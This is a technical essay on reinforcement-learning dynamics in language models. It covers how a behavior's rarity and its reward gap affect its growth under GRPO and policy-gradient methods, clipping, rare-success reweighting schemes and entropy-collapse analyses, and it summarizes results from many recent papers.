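Barzdukas and colleagues tested a language model in a setup closer to the example of C and R. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on multiple-choice questions that were each labeled with a year. The example answers came from three invented policies, each of which answers questions labeled up to a cutoff year and refuses later ones. The policies with cutoffs of 2024, 2025 and 2026 supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the examples, in that order. Each answer opens with the name of its policy, so the researchers could count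 the answers from each policy.

After fine-tuning, the model used the 2024 policy 78% of the time. Barzdukas and colleagues then ran GRPO on questions labeled 2025, rewarding correct answers. The 2024 policy refuses those questions and so gets no reward on them, and the 2025 policy's share of responses rose to 81%. Next they trained on questions labeled 2026, which only the 2026 policy answers. That policy's share rose to 96%, although it had accounted for only one example in twenty.

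Starting frequency still helps explain the first stage. The 2025 and 2026 policies both answer questions labeled 2025, so they earn about the same reward on them. If training had eliminated the 2024 policy and kept the other two at their starting ratio of 15 to 5, the 2025 policy would have finished at 75%, not far from the observed 81%. It seems that reward eliminated the most common policy and starting frequency largely determined which of the other two replaced it.

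The experiment was an easy test for the covariance view, because the most common policy earned nothing on the questions that counted and neither rival was very rare. For smaller differences in reward, Barzdukas and colleagues prove that even plain gradient ascent on the mixture weights eventually puts all the probability on the policies with the highest expected reward, whatever the starting weights, as long as none is zero. The proof doesn't give a useful limit on how long that takes.

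### Covariance differs from problem to problem

In the example of C and R, each behavior earned the same reward on every prompt. Real behaviors help on some problems and hurt on others, so an overall covariance can be misleading. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied such a case in *Select and Improve*. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, arithmetic problems in which arbitrary symbols stood for the numbers, so that it couldn't rely on arithmetic it had already learned. In an *evaluation* problem, the model applies a series of operations to a known number. In an *inversion* problem, it gets the result and has to find the starting number.

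The model could reason forward, taking the operations in order, or backward, undoing them from the last one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned one version on a mixture of both strategies, and it chose between them more or less at random. They fine-tuned two other versions, one on each strategy. The accuracy of these two versions on problems with six to nine steps, before any reinforcement learning, gives a rough estimate of the reward for each strategy.

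| Strategy | Evaluation problems | Inversion problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 97.1% | 10.7% | 57.0% |
| Backward | 11.9% | 38.9% | 24.5% |

When Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained the mixed model with GRPO on equal numbers of evaluation and inversion problems, it learned to reason forward on evaluation problems and backward on inversion problems. It ended up reasoning forward on about half of all problems, and its accuracy rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. Anyone who calculated a single covariance from the last column would have predicted that training makes the model reason forward everywhere, because forward reasoning succeeds more than twice as often as backward reasoning over all problems.

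Measuring the reward gap separately for each type of problem gives the right prediction. Forward reasoning has a gap of about +0.85 on evaluation problems and −0.28 on inversion problems, so its log-odds should rise on the first type and fall on the second. GRPO compares rollouts only within the same prompt, so its updates don't use the overall gap.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also varied the mix of problems. When evaluation problems made up 75% or 90% of the training set, forward reasoning rose to about the same share of responses. The researchers attribute this to the model learning which strategy suits which problem, with the training set determining how often it needed each one. Response counts from before and after the 90% run would, on their own, suggest that training had amplified a general tendency toward forward reasoning from 50% to 90%.

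The single-strategy versions confirm that reward can't strengthen a behavior the model never shows. The forward-only version got 10.7% of the inversion problems right before training and 11.0% afterward, so it apparently never found the backward strategy that would have solved them. The experiment provides little evidence about rare strategies, however, because the mixed version started out using both strategies equally often.

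### What the derivation assumes

The replicator equation uses each behavior's true average reward, but real training estimates it from a limited number of rollouts, and a group of eight contains no R rollout about 85% of the time. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics with Capped Implicit Exploration* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that sampling makes the update of Hennes and colleagues noisier than plain policy gradient. To be right on average, the update of Hennes and colleagues has to divide the push from each sampled action by that action's probability, so an action with a probability of 2% has its push multiplied by 50 on the few occasions when it is sampled.

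The crossing at t = 8.5 also depends on the rewards of C and R staying at 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose instead that each rollout passes or fails, and that half of the C rollouts and 90% of the R rollouts pass. The average rewards start out the same, but applying the replicator equation to individual rollouts shows that R never overtakes C. Passing C rollouts start at 30% of the total and passing R rollouts at 1.8%. They all earn a reward of 1, so the ratio of one group to the other never changes. Once training has removed the failures, C makes up 67% of rollouts and R only 4%.

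C survives in this version because its average reward rises toward 1 as its failing rollouts disappear. So whether R overtakes C depends on whether the model learns to avoid C's failures before it learns to switch from C to R. In *Select and Improve*, switching came first. The mixed model had matched strategies to problems after about 40 training steps, while its execution kept improving well after that. In Price's terms, the switching is selection and the better execution is transmission. This order favors the covariance view, but the evidence comes from one small model and synthetic problems.

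Finally, the derivation lets each response's probability change on its own, although a language model's responses all depend on the same weights. A post on the forum LessWrong works out a version of Price's equation for this situation. It replaces genes with the network's weights, and fitness with U, the training loss with its sign reversed. If x is any measurable property of the network, such as the probability that an agent approaches a carton of juice, then under gradient descent

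dx/dt = ∇x · ∇U

where both gradients are with respect to the weights. The post calls the right-hand side a "neural tangent covariance." It is large when the weight changes that would increase x are also the ones that would improve performance.

The post concludes that any property of a network changes at a rate equal to this covariance with U, provided the gradient is exact. Despite the name, this differs from the reward covariance of a behavior, which compares rollouts with one another. A behavior's growth also still depends on its frequency. According to the post, if the agent almost never approaches juice, small changes in the weights should barely affect how often it does, so the behavior should grow slowly even when it earns reward.

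Frank's common form shows why the two versions disagree. In this form, the change in a set of parameters is a force, such as the slope of performance, multiplied by a *metric*, a matrix that rescales movement in different directions. Natural gradient does this rescaling and plain gradient descent doesn't. The result that log-odds grow at a rate equal to the reward gap, regardless of frequency, depends on this rescaling.

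Under the equation for weights, a behavior can also grow without earning any reward of its own. Gradient descent can strengthen an unrewarded behavior along with a rewarded one if the same weight changes make both more likely.

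## Does rarity slow a rewarded behavior down?

Under natural policy gradient, rarity doesn't slow a rewarded behavior's growth in log-odds. But the usual training methods for language models, including GRPO, take gradient steps in the model's parameters. Under these methods, a rare behavior grows more slowly than a common one with the same reward gap, sometimes so slowly that the run ends before the growth is noticeable.

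### The growth law for vanilla policy gradient

Take the simplest model again, with one adjustable score for a behavior and one for everything else. The behavior has share p, and its reward gap is Δ. Vanilla policy gradient moves each score at a rate equal to its share times its advantage. The behavior's advantage is (1 − p)Δ and the advantage of everything else is −pΔ, so the first score rises at the rate p(1 − p)Δ and the second falls at the same rate. The log-odds are the difference between the two scores:

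d/dt log(p/(1 − p)) = 2p(1 − p) × Δ

The replicator equation has only Δ on the right-hand side. The factor of 2 doesn't matter, because a different step size would absorb it, but p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a behavior that occurs 50% of the time, about 0.01 at 1%, and about 0.001 at 0.1%.

The share changes p(1 − p) times as fast as the log-odds, so

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)² × Δ

For a small p, this is roughly 2p²Δ. The p is squared because the model samples a rare behavior less often, and because the same change in score moves a small probability less. If one behavior is ten times rarer than another with the same reward gap, it gains log-odds about ten times more slowly and percentage points about a hundred times more slowly.

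Growth of this kind is slow for a long time and then sudden. With a reward gap of 1, a behavior that starts at 0.1% needs 506 units of time to reach 50%. It takes about half of that time to reach 0.2%, so a developer who checked the run at the halfway point would see a gain of about 0.1 percentage points. Going from 1% to 50% takes only 54 units.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps rare behaviors when the behavior alone determines the reward. Suppose every rollout with the behavior earns 1 and every other rollout earns 0. The standard deviation is then √(p(1 − p)), and dividing the vanilla rate by it gives

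d/dt log(p/(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p))

At p = 0.001 this is about 32 times the vanilla rate.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, explain the difference by showing that, for pass/fail rewards, several training methods are gradient ascent on different functions of the pass probability p. Plain REINFORCE follows the gradient of p itself. GRPO with division by the standard deviation follows the gradient of approximately 2·arcsin √p, and a form of rejection sampling that fine-tunes the model on its own passing answers follows the gradient of approximately log p. Functions that are steeper near zero reinforce rare successes more strongly. Davis and Recht add that dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation would give gradient ascent on approximately the log-odds. In the two-score model, that would make the growth rate constant,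 as it is under the replicator equation.

The table gives the time a behavior needs to reach 50% when its reward gap is 1.

| Starting share | Natural policy gradient | Divided by standard deviation | Vanilla policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 9.8 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 32 | 506 |

Each method has its own step size, so units of time aren't comparable across columns, but the growth down each column is. Going from 1% to 0.1% adds 2.3 units in the first column, multiplies the time by a little over three in the second, and by more than nine in the third.

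The middle column uses the true standard deviation, but GRPO estimates it from one group. In a group of 16, the lowest pass rate above zero is 1 in 16. A formula in *SPPO* (2026) gives a success an advantage of √((1 − p̂)/p̂), where p̂ is the group's pass rate. A lone success among 16 rollouts therefore gets about 3.9, however rare the behavior is. With a true rate of 0.1% in place of p̂, the formula would give 31.6.

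Davis and Recht also derive the exact function that GRPO maximizes with a finite group. With groups of 16, the time is about 130 instead of 32 from a starting share of 0.1%, and about 16 instead of 9.8 from 1%. A tenfold drop in frequency therefore makes the time about eight times longer, which is close to vanilla policy gradient. The division mostly helps behaviors that are common enough to appear in a typical group.

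Dividing by the standard deviation also helps less when other things affect the reward. If rollouts without the behavior sometimes pass and sometimes fail, the standard deviation doesn't shrink toward zero as the behavior becomes rarer, so the division no longer compensates for rarity. The division also can't change which of two behaviors on the same prompt gets the larger push.

### When a common behavior also earns reward

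A rare behavior is harder to amplify when a common one is also better than average. In the earlier example, C starts at 60% with a mean reward of 0.50, and R starts at 2% with a mean reward of 0.90. Vanilla policy gradient pushes each behavior's score by its share times its advantage, which equals its reward covariance, so C's score gets a push of +0.029 and R's only +0.009. Natural policy gradient pushes each score by the advantage alone, which favors R.

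Solving the vanilla equations forward, with each behavior's reward fixed, shows how long this lasts. The odds of C over R widen from 30 to 1 to about 40 to 1 before R's push exceeds C's. C's score keeps rising until the average reward passes 0.50, at about t = 70. By then C makes up about 90% of rollouts, compared with a peak of 66% under the replicator equation, and R is still below 3%. After that C has a negative advantage, so its score falls, slowly at first, and R catches up just before t = 140. The same behavior wins under both rules, but under vanilla policy gradient a developer could train for half that time and conclude that C had won for good.

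*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) has a more extreme example with three actions, which earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. It compares two runs, both of which start with a 94% probability of choosing the worst action. When the best action starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, vanilla policy gradient is close to the optimum after 100 iterations. When the best starts at 1% and the second-best at 5%, the policy first moves toward the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 iterations to get away from it.

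Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call the mechanism self-trapping. The worst action keeps the average reward below 0.9, so the second-best action has a positive advantage. As the second-best action becomes common, nearly all of that advantage goes into raising its score. The best action has a larger advantage, but its probability is so low that its score barely rises.

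### What the theory of reward errors proves

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove more general versions of both effects in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They find that whether a mistake in the reward function does damage depends on the starting model. Their proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients, and a policy whose scores are linear in fixed features of the outputs.

One result is that if two reward functions differ only on outputs with a low enough starting probability, the policies they train stay close together over a limited run. This happens because vanilla policy gradient multiplies each output's contribution to the gradient by the output's probability. The proof uses exact gradients, which include every output, so the result doesn't depend on the model rarely sampling the improbable ones.

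The guarantee is very conservative, though. Suppose the outputs' features have length one, the rewards differ by the maximum amount, and the goal is to keep the two policies within 5% of each other. The theorem guarantees this for one unit of training time only if the outputs' combined starting probability is at most about two in a million. Each further unit of time divides that limit by about 22,000. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a behavior that starts at 1% and has a long time to grow.

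Shang and colleagues' main theorem proves that an output of middling quality can delay training for an arbitrarily long time if it starts out more likely than the best output and the best output starts out rare enough. The middling output gains first, and the best output's probability falls until the middling one is close to certain. The gradient then almost vanishes, because a policy that nearly always gives the same answer has little variation in reward to learn from. In their simulations, the best output earned 1, the middling one 0.8 and all the rest −1. When the reward wrongly gave the middling output −1 too, the policy went directly to the best one, which shows that a mistake in the reward can speed up training.

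Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on prompts that each asked for a response meeting two constraints. They compared giving half credit for each constraint with giving credit only for meeting both. When the starting model met one constraint much more often than the other, half credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, whereas the stricter reward could teach it both. When the starting rates were similar, both schemes tended to work. But in some cases with very unequal starting rates, the model learned both constraints quickly from half credit, even where the stricter reward failed. The starting rates mattered in these experiments, but they didn't predict the outcome by themselves.

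These results support the frequency view more strongly than the equal-reward case did, because the common behavior can win for a long time even though it earns less reward. They don't support the claim that it wins permanently. With exact gradients and a separate score for each behavior, vanilla policy gradient eventually reaches the best behavior.

### Groups that never contain the behavior

Real training estimates gradients from sampled rollouts. If a behavior appears in 0.1% of rollouts, the chance that a group of 16 contains it is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%. When it does appear, it is usually in a single rollout. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that such updates are noisy because they reinforce everything in the one successful rollout, with no second success to average out its incidental details.

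The groups without the behavior can also make it less likely. Probabilities have to sum to one, so when training makes the sampled successes more likely, it takes probability from responses it didn't sample, including good ones. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies this as one reason GRPO concentrates on a few correct solutions and loses the others.

*F-GRPO* (2026) measured this kind of loss in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers took a fixed set of correct solutions that the starting model rarely produced and checked how much less likely they became after training with groups of 2, 8 and 32 rollouts. The loss was largest with groups of 8, smaller with 32 and smallest with 2. Perhaps groups of 2 seldom contain both a pass and a fail, so they change the model little, while groups of 32 catch more of the rare solutions. Groups of 8 would then be large enough to reinforce common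 solutions but too small to find rare ones.

### Counting the groups that succeed

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) used a text puzzle of their own design to determine how often a rare behavior must succeed during a training run before the model learns it. The player has to clear obstacles, such as a locked chest, before leaving a room. Each obstacle has a default tool, such as a key, which normally works 80% of the time. In some games the lock has changed, so the key never works and another tool, such as a hammer, does. A failed key gives the same message in both kinds of game. For an obstacle that changes in 5% of games, the best policy is to try the key twice and then switch to the other tool.

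The researchers trained small language models from scratch, most of them with 10.7 million parameters, on 9 million games played by a script. This let them set how rare a timely switch was in the training data. Among decisions made after two failures, the rate ranged from 1 in 23 to 1 in 23,000. They then ran GRPO on the models for 200 steps of 512 attempts, with no KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation. They took one gradient step per batch, so clipping had no effect.

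Nine of 10 runs with small groups learned the switch when it occurred in 1 of 23 decisions, but none of 90 runs did when it occurred in 1 of 232 or fewer. In those 90 runs, training cut the small probability that the starting model gave to the hammer by between a quarter and a half. Using the key still won most games, so training kept reinforcing it.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested nine obstacles in each of 210 runs. The model learned to switch tools at none of the obstacles in 138 runs, at all nine in 53, and at only some in 19. The vanilla growth law partly explains why so few runs had mixed results. Growth under this law is slow and then rises suddenly, so a run of fixed length either reaches the rise or misses it. The researchers suggest that the obstacles also depend on one shared habit of switching tools, so a success on any of them counts toward all nine.

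To predict whether the model would learn to switch in a given run, the researchers first computed, before training, the probability q that a single attempt would switch in time and win. A group of N attempts contains at least one such win with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, and summing this over all groups in the run gives the expected number of successful groups. Across 400 runs, the chance that the model would learn to switch on most of the obstacles was 10% at about 10 expected successful groups, 50% at about 35, and 90% at about 80.

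The number of groups with a success predicted takeoff better than the number of successful attempts. When the researchers divided the same 102,400 attempts into groups of 4 or 16, 9 of 10 runs took off, but with groups of 256 only 1 of 10 did, although the models found the hammer about as often. The expected update is nearly the same for every group size, so the growth law alone would not have predicted the difference. The researchers explain that a second success in a group adds little because the first already points the update toward the hammer.

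Some of the runs that had failed took off with a larger budget. With the switch in 1 of 232 decisions, the researchers gave 20 new runs four or eight times as many attempts, and 15 took off, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. Based on the same count, a switch ten times rarer still would need about 40 times the original budget for even odds of taking off. The extra attempts were more effective in one long run than in several restarts. A single long run took off for 9 of 10 seeds, but when the researchers split the same budget into eight fresh starts, only 3 of 10 seeds had any run that took off. This is expected if early growth is slow, because each restart discards the progress made so far.

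The researchers repeated part of the experiment under twelve changes to the training method. Dividing by the standard deviation and using a strong KL penalty each raised the number of successful groups needed by about half. The first result is surprising because the division is supposed to help rare successes. Perhaps it also gave more weight to groups in which almost every attempt won with the key, which favor the key.

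The study gives good evidence that a behavior that seems too rare to learn can simply be too rare to learn within a given training budget. The figure of 35 groups may not apply elsewhere, because the researchers tie it to their puzzle and training method, and their largest model had 85 million parameters. They looked at OLMo-3-7B, a model pretrained on ordinary text, but it didn't play whole games reliably enough for reinforcement learning.

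### How clipping limits rare tokens

Clipping also limits rare behaviors in runs that take several gradient steps on each batch. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that clipping has no effect while a token's probability is the same as when the model sampled the batch, and that it never puts a hard cap on the probability.

The bound applies to the ratio between the new and old probabilities, so the room for an increase is proportional to the old probability, as *BandPO* (2026) points out. In an example from *UP* (2026), where the upper bound is 28% above the old probability, a token that starts at 1% stops being pushed up once it reaches 1.28%.

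*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is a poor measure of the size of an update. If a token rises from 0.01% to 1%, the ratio is 100, far outside the usual bounds of 0.8 and 1.2, even though the probability changed by less than one percentage point. If a token falls from 99% to 80%, a change of 19 points, the ratio is 0.81, which is within the bounds.

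Clipping limits a rare token to a small gain in percentage points per batch, but this matters less over a whole run because the limit is reset with each batch. A token that starts at 1% and rises by 28% of its current probability on every batch passes 50% after 16 batches. This exponential growth at the clipping limit is far faster than the growth law predicts for a rare behavior under vanilla policy gradient. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens that already get strong upward updates. It can't explain why a behavior fails to grow when most groups never contain it, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found such failures without clipping.

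Two common remedies are Clip-Higher, which raises the upper bound on the probability ratio, and CISPO, which keeps applying the gradient even after the ratio has become large. Both let a rare token's probability rise further on one batch, but neither makes the model sample the token more often in the first place.

### Update rules that favor rare successes

Two methods from 2026 change the weights in the update so that rare successes count for more. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, multiplies each term of the policy gradient by a gate that depends on the advantage U and the *surprisal*, −log π, which is large for improbable actions:

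gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−U × surprisal))

For an action with a probability of 1%, the gate is 0.91 when the advantage is +0.5 and 0.09 when it is −0.5. The gate therefore preserves most of the update from a rare success and removes most of the update from a rare failure. For an action with a probability of 90%, the gate is close to 0.5 for both advantages.

Osband's main test used images of handwritten digits. The network guessed each digit and was told only whether the guess was right. With one guess per image, the new method reached an error rate that the standard policy gradient approaches only as the number of guesses per image grows without limit, so reduced sampling noise can't explain the result. The standard method weights each image by the network's current chance of getting it right, which puts most of the weight on images the network already recognizes. The new method's gate shifts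 some of that weight to harder images.

Mei and Osband show that the gate also weakens the self-trapping mechanism. In the three-action example, policy gradient with the gate escapes the bad starting point much faster than vanilla policy gradient, which takes 7,000 iterations. For a version that ignores every action with a below-average reward, they prove that the escape time grows at most logarithmically with the ratio of the dominant action's probability to the best action's.

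Rarity still matters in that limit. The formula also divides by the combined share of all actions except the dominant one, and the theorem applies only when the best action makes up some minimum fraction of that share. The guaranteed time therefore grows at least in inverse proportion to the best action's probability. The gate can't remove this slow start, because it gives a rare success at most about twice the weight of a common one, while vanilla policy gradient shrinks the push on an action with 0.1% probability by a factor of a thousand. Osband leaves open whether the method's advantages carry over to large language models.

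The second method makes a larger correction. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) consider every possible reward threshold, where p is now the probability that the policy exceeds the threshold. Ordinary training maximizes the average of these probabilities. TailRL maximizes the average of their logarithms, which weights each threshold's gradient by 1/p. With pass/fail rewards, TailRL maximizes log p. In the two-score model, the log-odds then rise at the rate 2(1 − p), which is almost the same for every rare behavior.

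They tested it on a task much like the example of C and R. Qwen3-1.7B received slow programs and had to write faster ones. An incorrect program earned 0, and a correct one earned its speedup, so copying the input earned 1. Before training, 74.4% of the rollouts were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster.

GRPO and RLOO, a similar method without the division, both taught the model to copy its input. More than 98% of its programs were correct, and the mean reward settled just below 1. With TailRL, the model made more mistakes, but its mean reward rose to 2.92. On new problems, the best of 1,024 attempts averaged 7.7 times the input's speed after TailRL and 0.98 times after GRPO.

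Here a common, mediocre behavior seems to have spread instead of a rare, better one in a real language model. Whether this counts against the covariance view depends on whether we compare copying with fast, correct programs or with attempted rewrites. Fast, correct programs earned more than copies, but the model could only produce them by attempting rewrites, many of which presumably failed. If an attempted rewrite earned less on average than a copy at the start of training, the covariance view also predicts that copying would spread. The TailRL result shows that rewriting could earn more once the model had practiced it.

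TailRL's correction has a limit much like the one on GRPO's division. With N rollouts per prompt, a rare success can get at most N times its ordinary weight. A group of 16 therefore caps the increase at 16 times, even if fully compensating for a 0.1% success rate would require 1,000 times. TailRL still learned to solve mazes from starting models that found a shortest path only 0.01% of the time, while GRPO and RLOO didn't learn reliably. Partial credit probably helped, because paths that ended near the goal were common enough to sample, and training could improve on them.

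Without partial credit, a trainer who wants the full 1/p weight must first find successes. Davis and Recht describe a procedure that optimizes log p exactly by sampling answers to a question until a fixed number are correct. A behavior with a success rate of 0.1% then grows as fast per update as a much more common one, but each success takes an average of 1,000 rollouts.

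## What entropy-collapse analyses measure

A rare behavior can grow only if the policy keeps sampling it, and a low-entropy policy rarely samples anything unusual. In reinforcement learning runs without special countermeasures, entropy often drops sharply near the start, which researchers call *entropy collapse*. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains the drop with a covariance that measures whether training is concentrating the policy on options it already prefers. This is different from a behavior's covariance with reward and doesn't identify which behavior is growing, so the paper's theorem doesn't directly support the view that covariance with reward decides which behaviors grow.

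### How one update changes entropy

For a policy choosing among several options, such as possible next tokens, entropy is H = −Σ πᵢ log πᵢ. Suppose an update changes the score of option i, also called its *logit*, by a small amount δᵢ. The option's probability then changes by approximately

πᵢ (δᵢ − δ̄)

where δ̄ is the average logit change, weighted by probability. An option becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than this average.

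Differentiating H with respect to πᵢ gives −(log πᵢ + 1). The 1 drops out because the changes in probability sum to zero, which leaves

change in H ≈ −Σ πᵢ (δᵢ − δ̄) log πᵢ = −Cov(log π, δ)

Entropy therefore falls when the largest increases go to the logits of options that were already likely. The next step is to substitute the logit changes that each learning rule makes, which are η·π·A for vanilla policy gradient and η·A for natural policy gradient, where η is the learning rate:

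vanilla: change in H ≈ −η · Cov(log π, π·A)

natural: change in H ≈ −η · Cov(log π, A)

Cui and colleagues credit the natural-gradient version to earlier work by Jiacai Liu. This version is the selection term of Price's equation, with log-probability as the trait. An update also changes the log-probabilities, but those changes average to zero, so there is no transmission term.

Under natural policy gradient, rewarding a common option lowers entropy and rewarding a rare one raises it. The effects reverse for options with a negative advantage, so making a rare option less likely also lowers entropy.

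### The same rewards can raise or lower entropy

The example of C, R and O shows how the two covariances differ. Cov(log π, A) is the sum over behaviors of each behavior's reward covariance times its log-probability relative to the policy's average of −0.75.

| Behavior | Reward covariance | Log-probability relative to average | Contribution, natural | Contribution, vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
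| C | +0.029 | +0.24 | +0.007 | +0.004 |
| R | +0.009 | −3.16 | −0.028 | −0.0004 |
| O | −0.038 | −0.22 | +0.008 | +0.003 |
| Sum | 0 | | −0.013 | +0.007 |

With natural policy gradient, the sum is −0.013, so entropy rises, almost entirely because of R. With vanilla policy gradient, R's logit changes only 2% as much as it does under natural policy gradient, so R contributes almost nothing to the sum. The sum is then +0.007, and entropy falls. The rewards are the same in both cases, and under both rules C and R gain share at this first step while O loses it.

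Entropy can change direction during a run while the same behavior keeps growing. Under the replicator equation, R's share grows throughout, but entropy rises from 0.75 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) to about 0.95 near t = 7, then falls to 0.59 by t = 12 because R, once rare, is becoming dominant. Under vanilla policy gradient, entropy falls to about 0.4 by t = 70 because C has taken over, and it must rise back to at least 0.69 by the time R catches up with C. Entropy can therefore fall when either a common behavior or a formerly rare one takes over.

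### Entropy and test scores

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. They found that a simple curve related the score R on validation problems to the entropy H:

R = −a · e^H + b

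The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. When entropy reaches zero, the score is b − a, which Cui and colleagues interpret as the highest score the run can reach. For the Qwen2.5 models, they fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and used it to predict the next 200, with an average error of 0.9% on mathematics and 1.2% on code. Three algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B.

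The fit is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't show that a model must lose entropy to improve. Any two quantities that change quickly and then level off can lie close to a smooth curve when plotted against each other. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an adjustable entropy bonus that kept entropy near its starting value of 0.37 nats per token. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept rising and passed that of a run in which entropy collapsed. The two findings are compatible because Cui and colleagues had limited their curve to runs without such interventions. But the ceiling evidently isn't a fixed property of the model.

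Entropy is also a poor guide for comparing training methods. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the methods' benchmark rankings didn't match their entropy rankings. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it still solved 71.0% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 77.2% for the best method on that test.

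### A few tokens with very large covariances

To control entropy during training, Cui and colleagues looked for the tokens driving it down. They subtracted the batch averages from each sampled token's log-probability and advantage, then multiplied the two differences to get a covariance score. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the scores averaged 0.003 over all tokens, 3.112 over the top 0.2%, and 5.654 over the top 0.02%. They conclude that a small number of outliers dominate the entropy collapse.

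In the same figures, the overall average is small because large positive and negative scores nearly cancel. The top half of the tokens averaged 0.152, so the bottom half must have averaged about −0.146. The top 0.2% of tokens alone add about 0.006 to the overall average, which is only about 0.003. Intervening on very few tokens can therefore reverse the average's sign.

The outliers are probably rare tokens in failed responses, rather than the common tokens in successful responses that people usually associate with entropy collapse. With eight responses per prompt and pass/fail rewards, an advantage can't be much above 2.6. A token's log-probability can exceed the average by at most the policy's average entropy, because no log-probability is above zero. If that entropy was near the 0.37 nats that Jin and colleagues measured in the related mathematics model, a common token in a successful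 response could score at most about 1. A score above 5 would then have to come from a rare token in a failed response, where both factors are negative.

Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies based on these scores:

- **Clip-Cov** takes a random selection of tokens with scores between 1 and 5, amounting to 0.02% of the batch, and leaves them out of the gradient.
- **KL-Cov** takes the tokens with the highest scores, 0.2% of the batch for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for the 32-billion one, and penalizes movement away from the policy that generated the batch.

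If the arithmetic above is right, both methods mostly weaken the downward push on rare tokens in failed responses. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks and includes Clip-Higher, the earlier remedy that raises the upper clipping bound, for comparison.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
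| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

When entropy leveled off under GRPO, entropy under KL-Cov was still more than ten times higher. Simpler methods worked less well. An ordinary entropy bonus had little effect when it was small and made entropy explode when it was large. Even the setting that stabilized entropy didn't beat the other baselines. A KL penalty toward the reference model also kept entropy stable but lowered the scores.

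Jin and colleagues found a more limited benefit when they tried both remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 44.99% with GRPO, 44.96% with Clip-Cov and 43.54% with KL-Cov. The remedies helped only when the model had 64 attempts at each problem. It then solved 71.26% of problems at least once after GRPO, 75.83% after Clip-Cov and 74.43% after KL-Cov. The remedies seem to have preserved alternative solutions without making the model more reliable.

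They also tried leaving out the same proportion of tokens at random from those with positive advantages. This gave 44.88% average accuracy and 73.13% with 64 attempts, so selecting tokens by covariance made almost no difference to average accuracy and perhaps a small difference with 64 attempts. This is surprising if Clip-Cov mainly acts on tokens in failed responses, because the random version acts only on tokens in successful ones. Restraining updates from either kind of response seems to slow entropy collapse.

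Clip-Cov can also fail badly during a long training run. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its responses had grown to the length limit, and it had almost stopped giving answers in the required format. Around that time, most updates contained no differences in reward to learn from and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on.

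### Does the covariance track measured entropy?

Cui and colleagues checked the vanilla version of the theorem on Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO with one gradient step per batch and no clipping. They treated each whole response as a single option and divided its log-probability by its length, which the theorem doesn't do. The covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves, large at first and smaller later. The covariance stayed positive throughout, which fits the steady decline in entropy. It was also larger on easier prompts, where the model's confident answers were more often right. Their description of the experiment supports only a similar trend, although they write in the abstract that the two quantities "matched exactly."

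Jin and colleagues found no closer match when they compared both token-level covariances with the measured change in entropy across five training setups for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The covariances and the entropy change fluctuated a lot, and the rank correlations between them were generally close to zero. Reusing old rollouts can't fully explain these weak correlations, because one setup took only one gradient step per batch.

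They hypothesize that the theory assumes the wrong optimizer. The derivation uses plain gradient steps, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients. With AdamW, a logit no longer moves in proportion to π·A. This criticism applies only to the second half of the derivation. The first half, in which entropy changes by −Cov(log π, δ), holds for small changes in any softmax policy under any optimizer. Recording the actual logit changes would therefore test the hypothesis directly.

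Shared weights are another possible cause. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version of the theorem that allows for them. Write u(a) for the gradient of log π(a) in the model's weights and L(a) for the log-probability of a relative to the average. If a and a′ are two independent draws from the policy in the same state, and α is the learning rate, then

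change in H ≈ −α · E[ A(a) · L(a′) · u(a)·u(a′) ]

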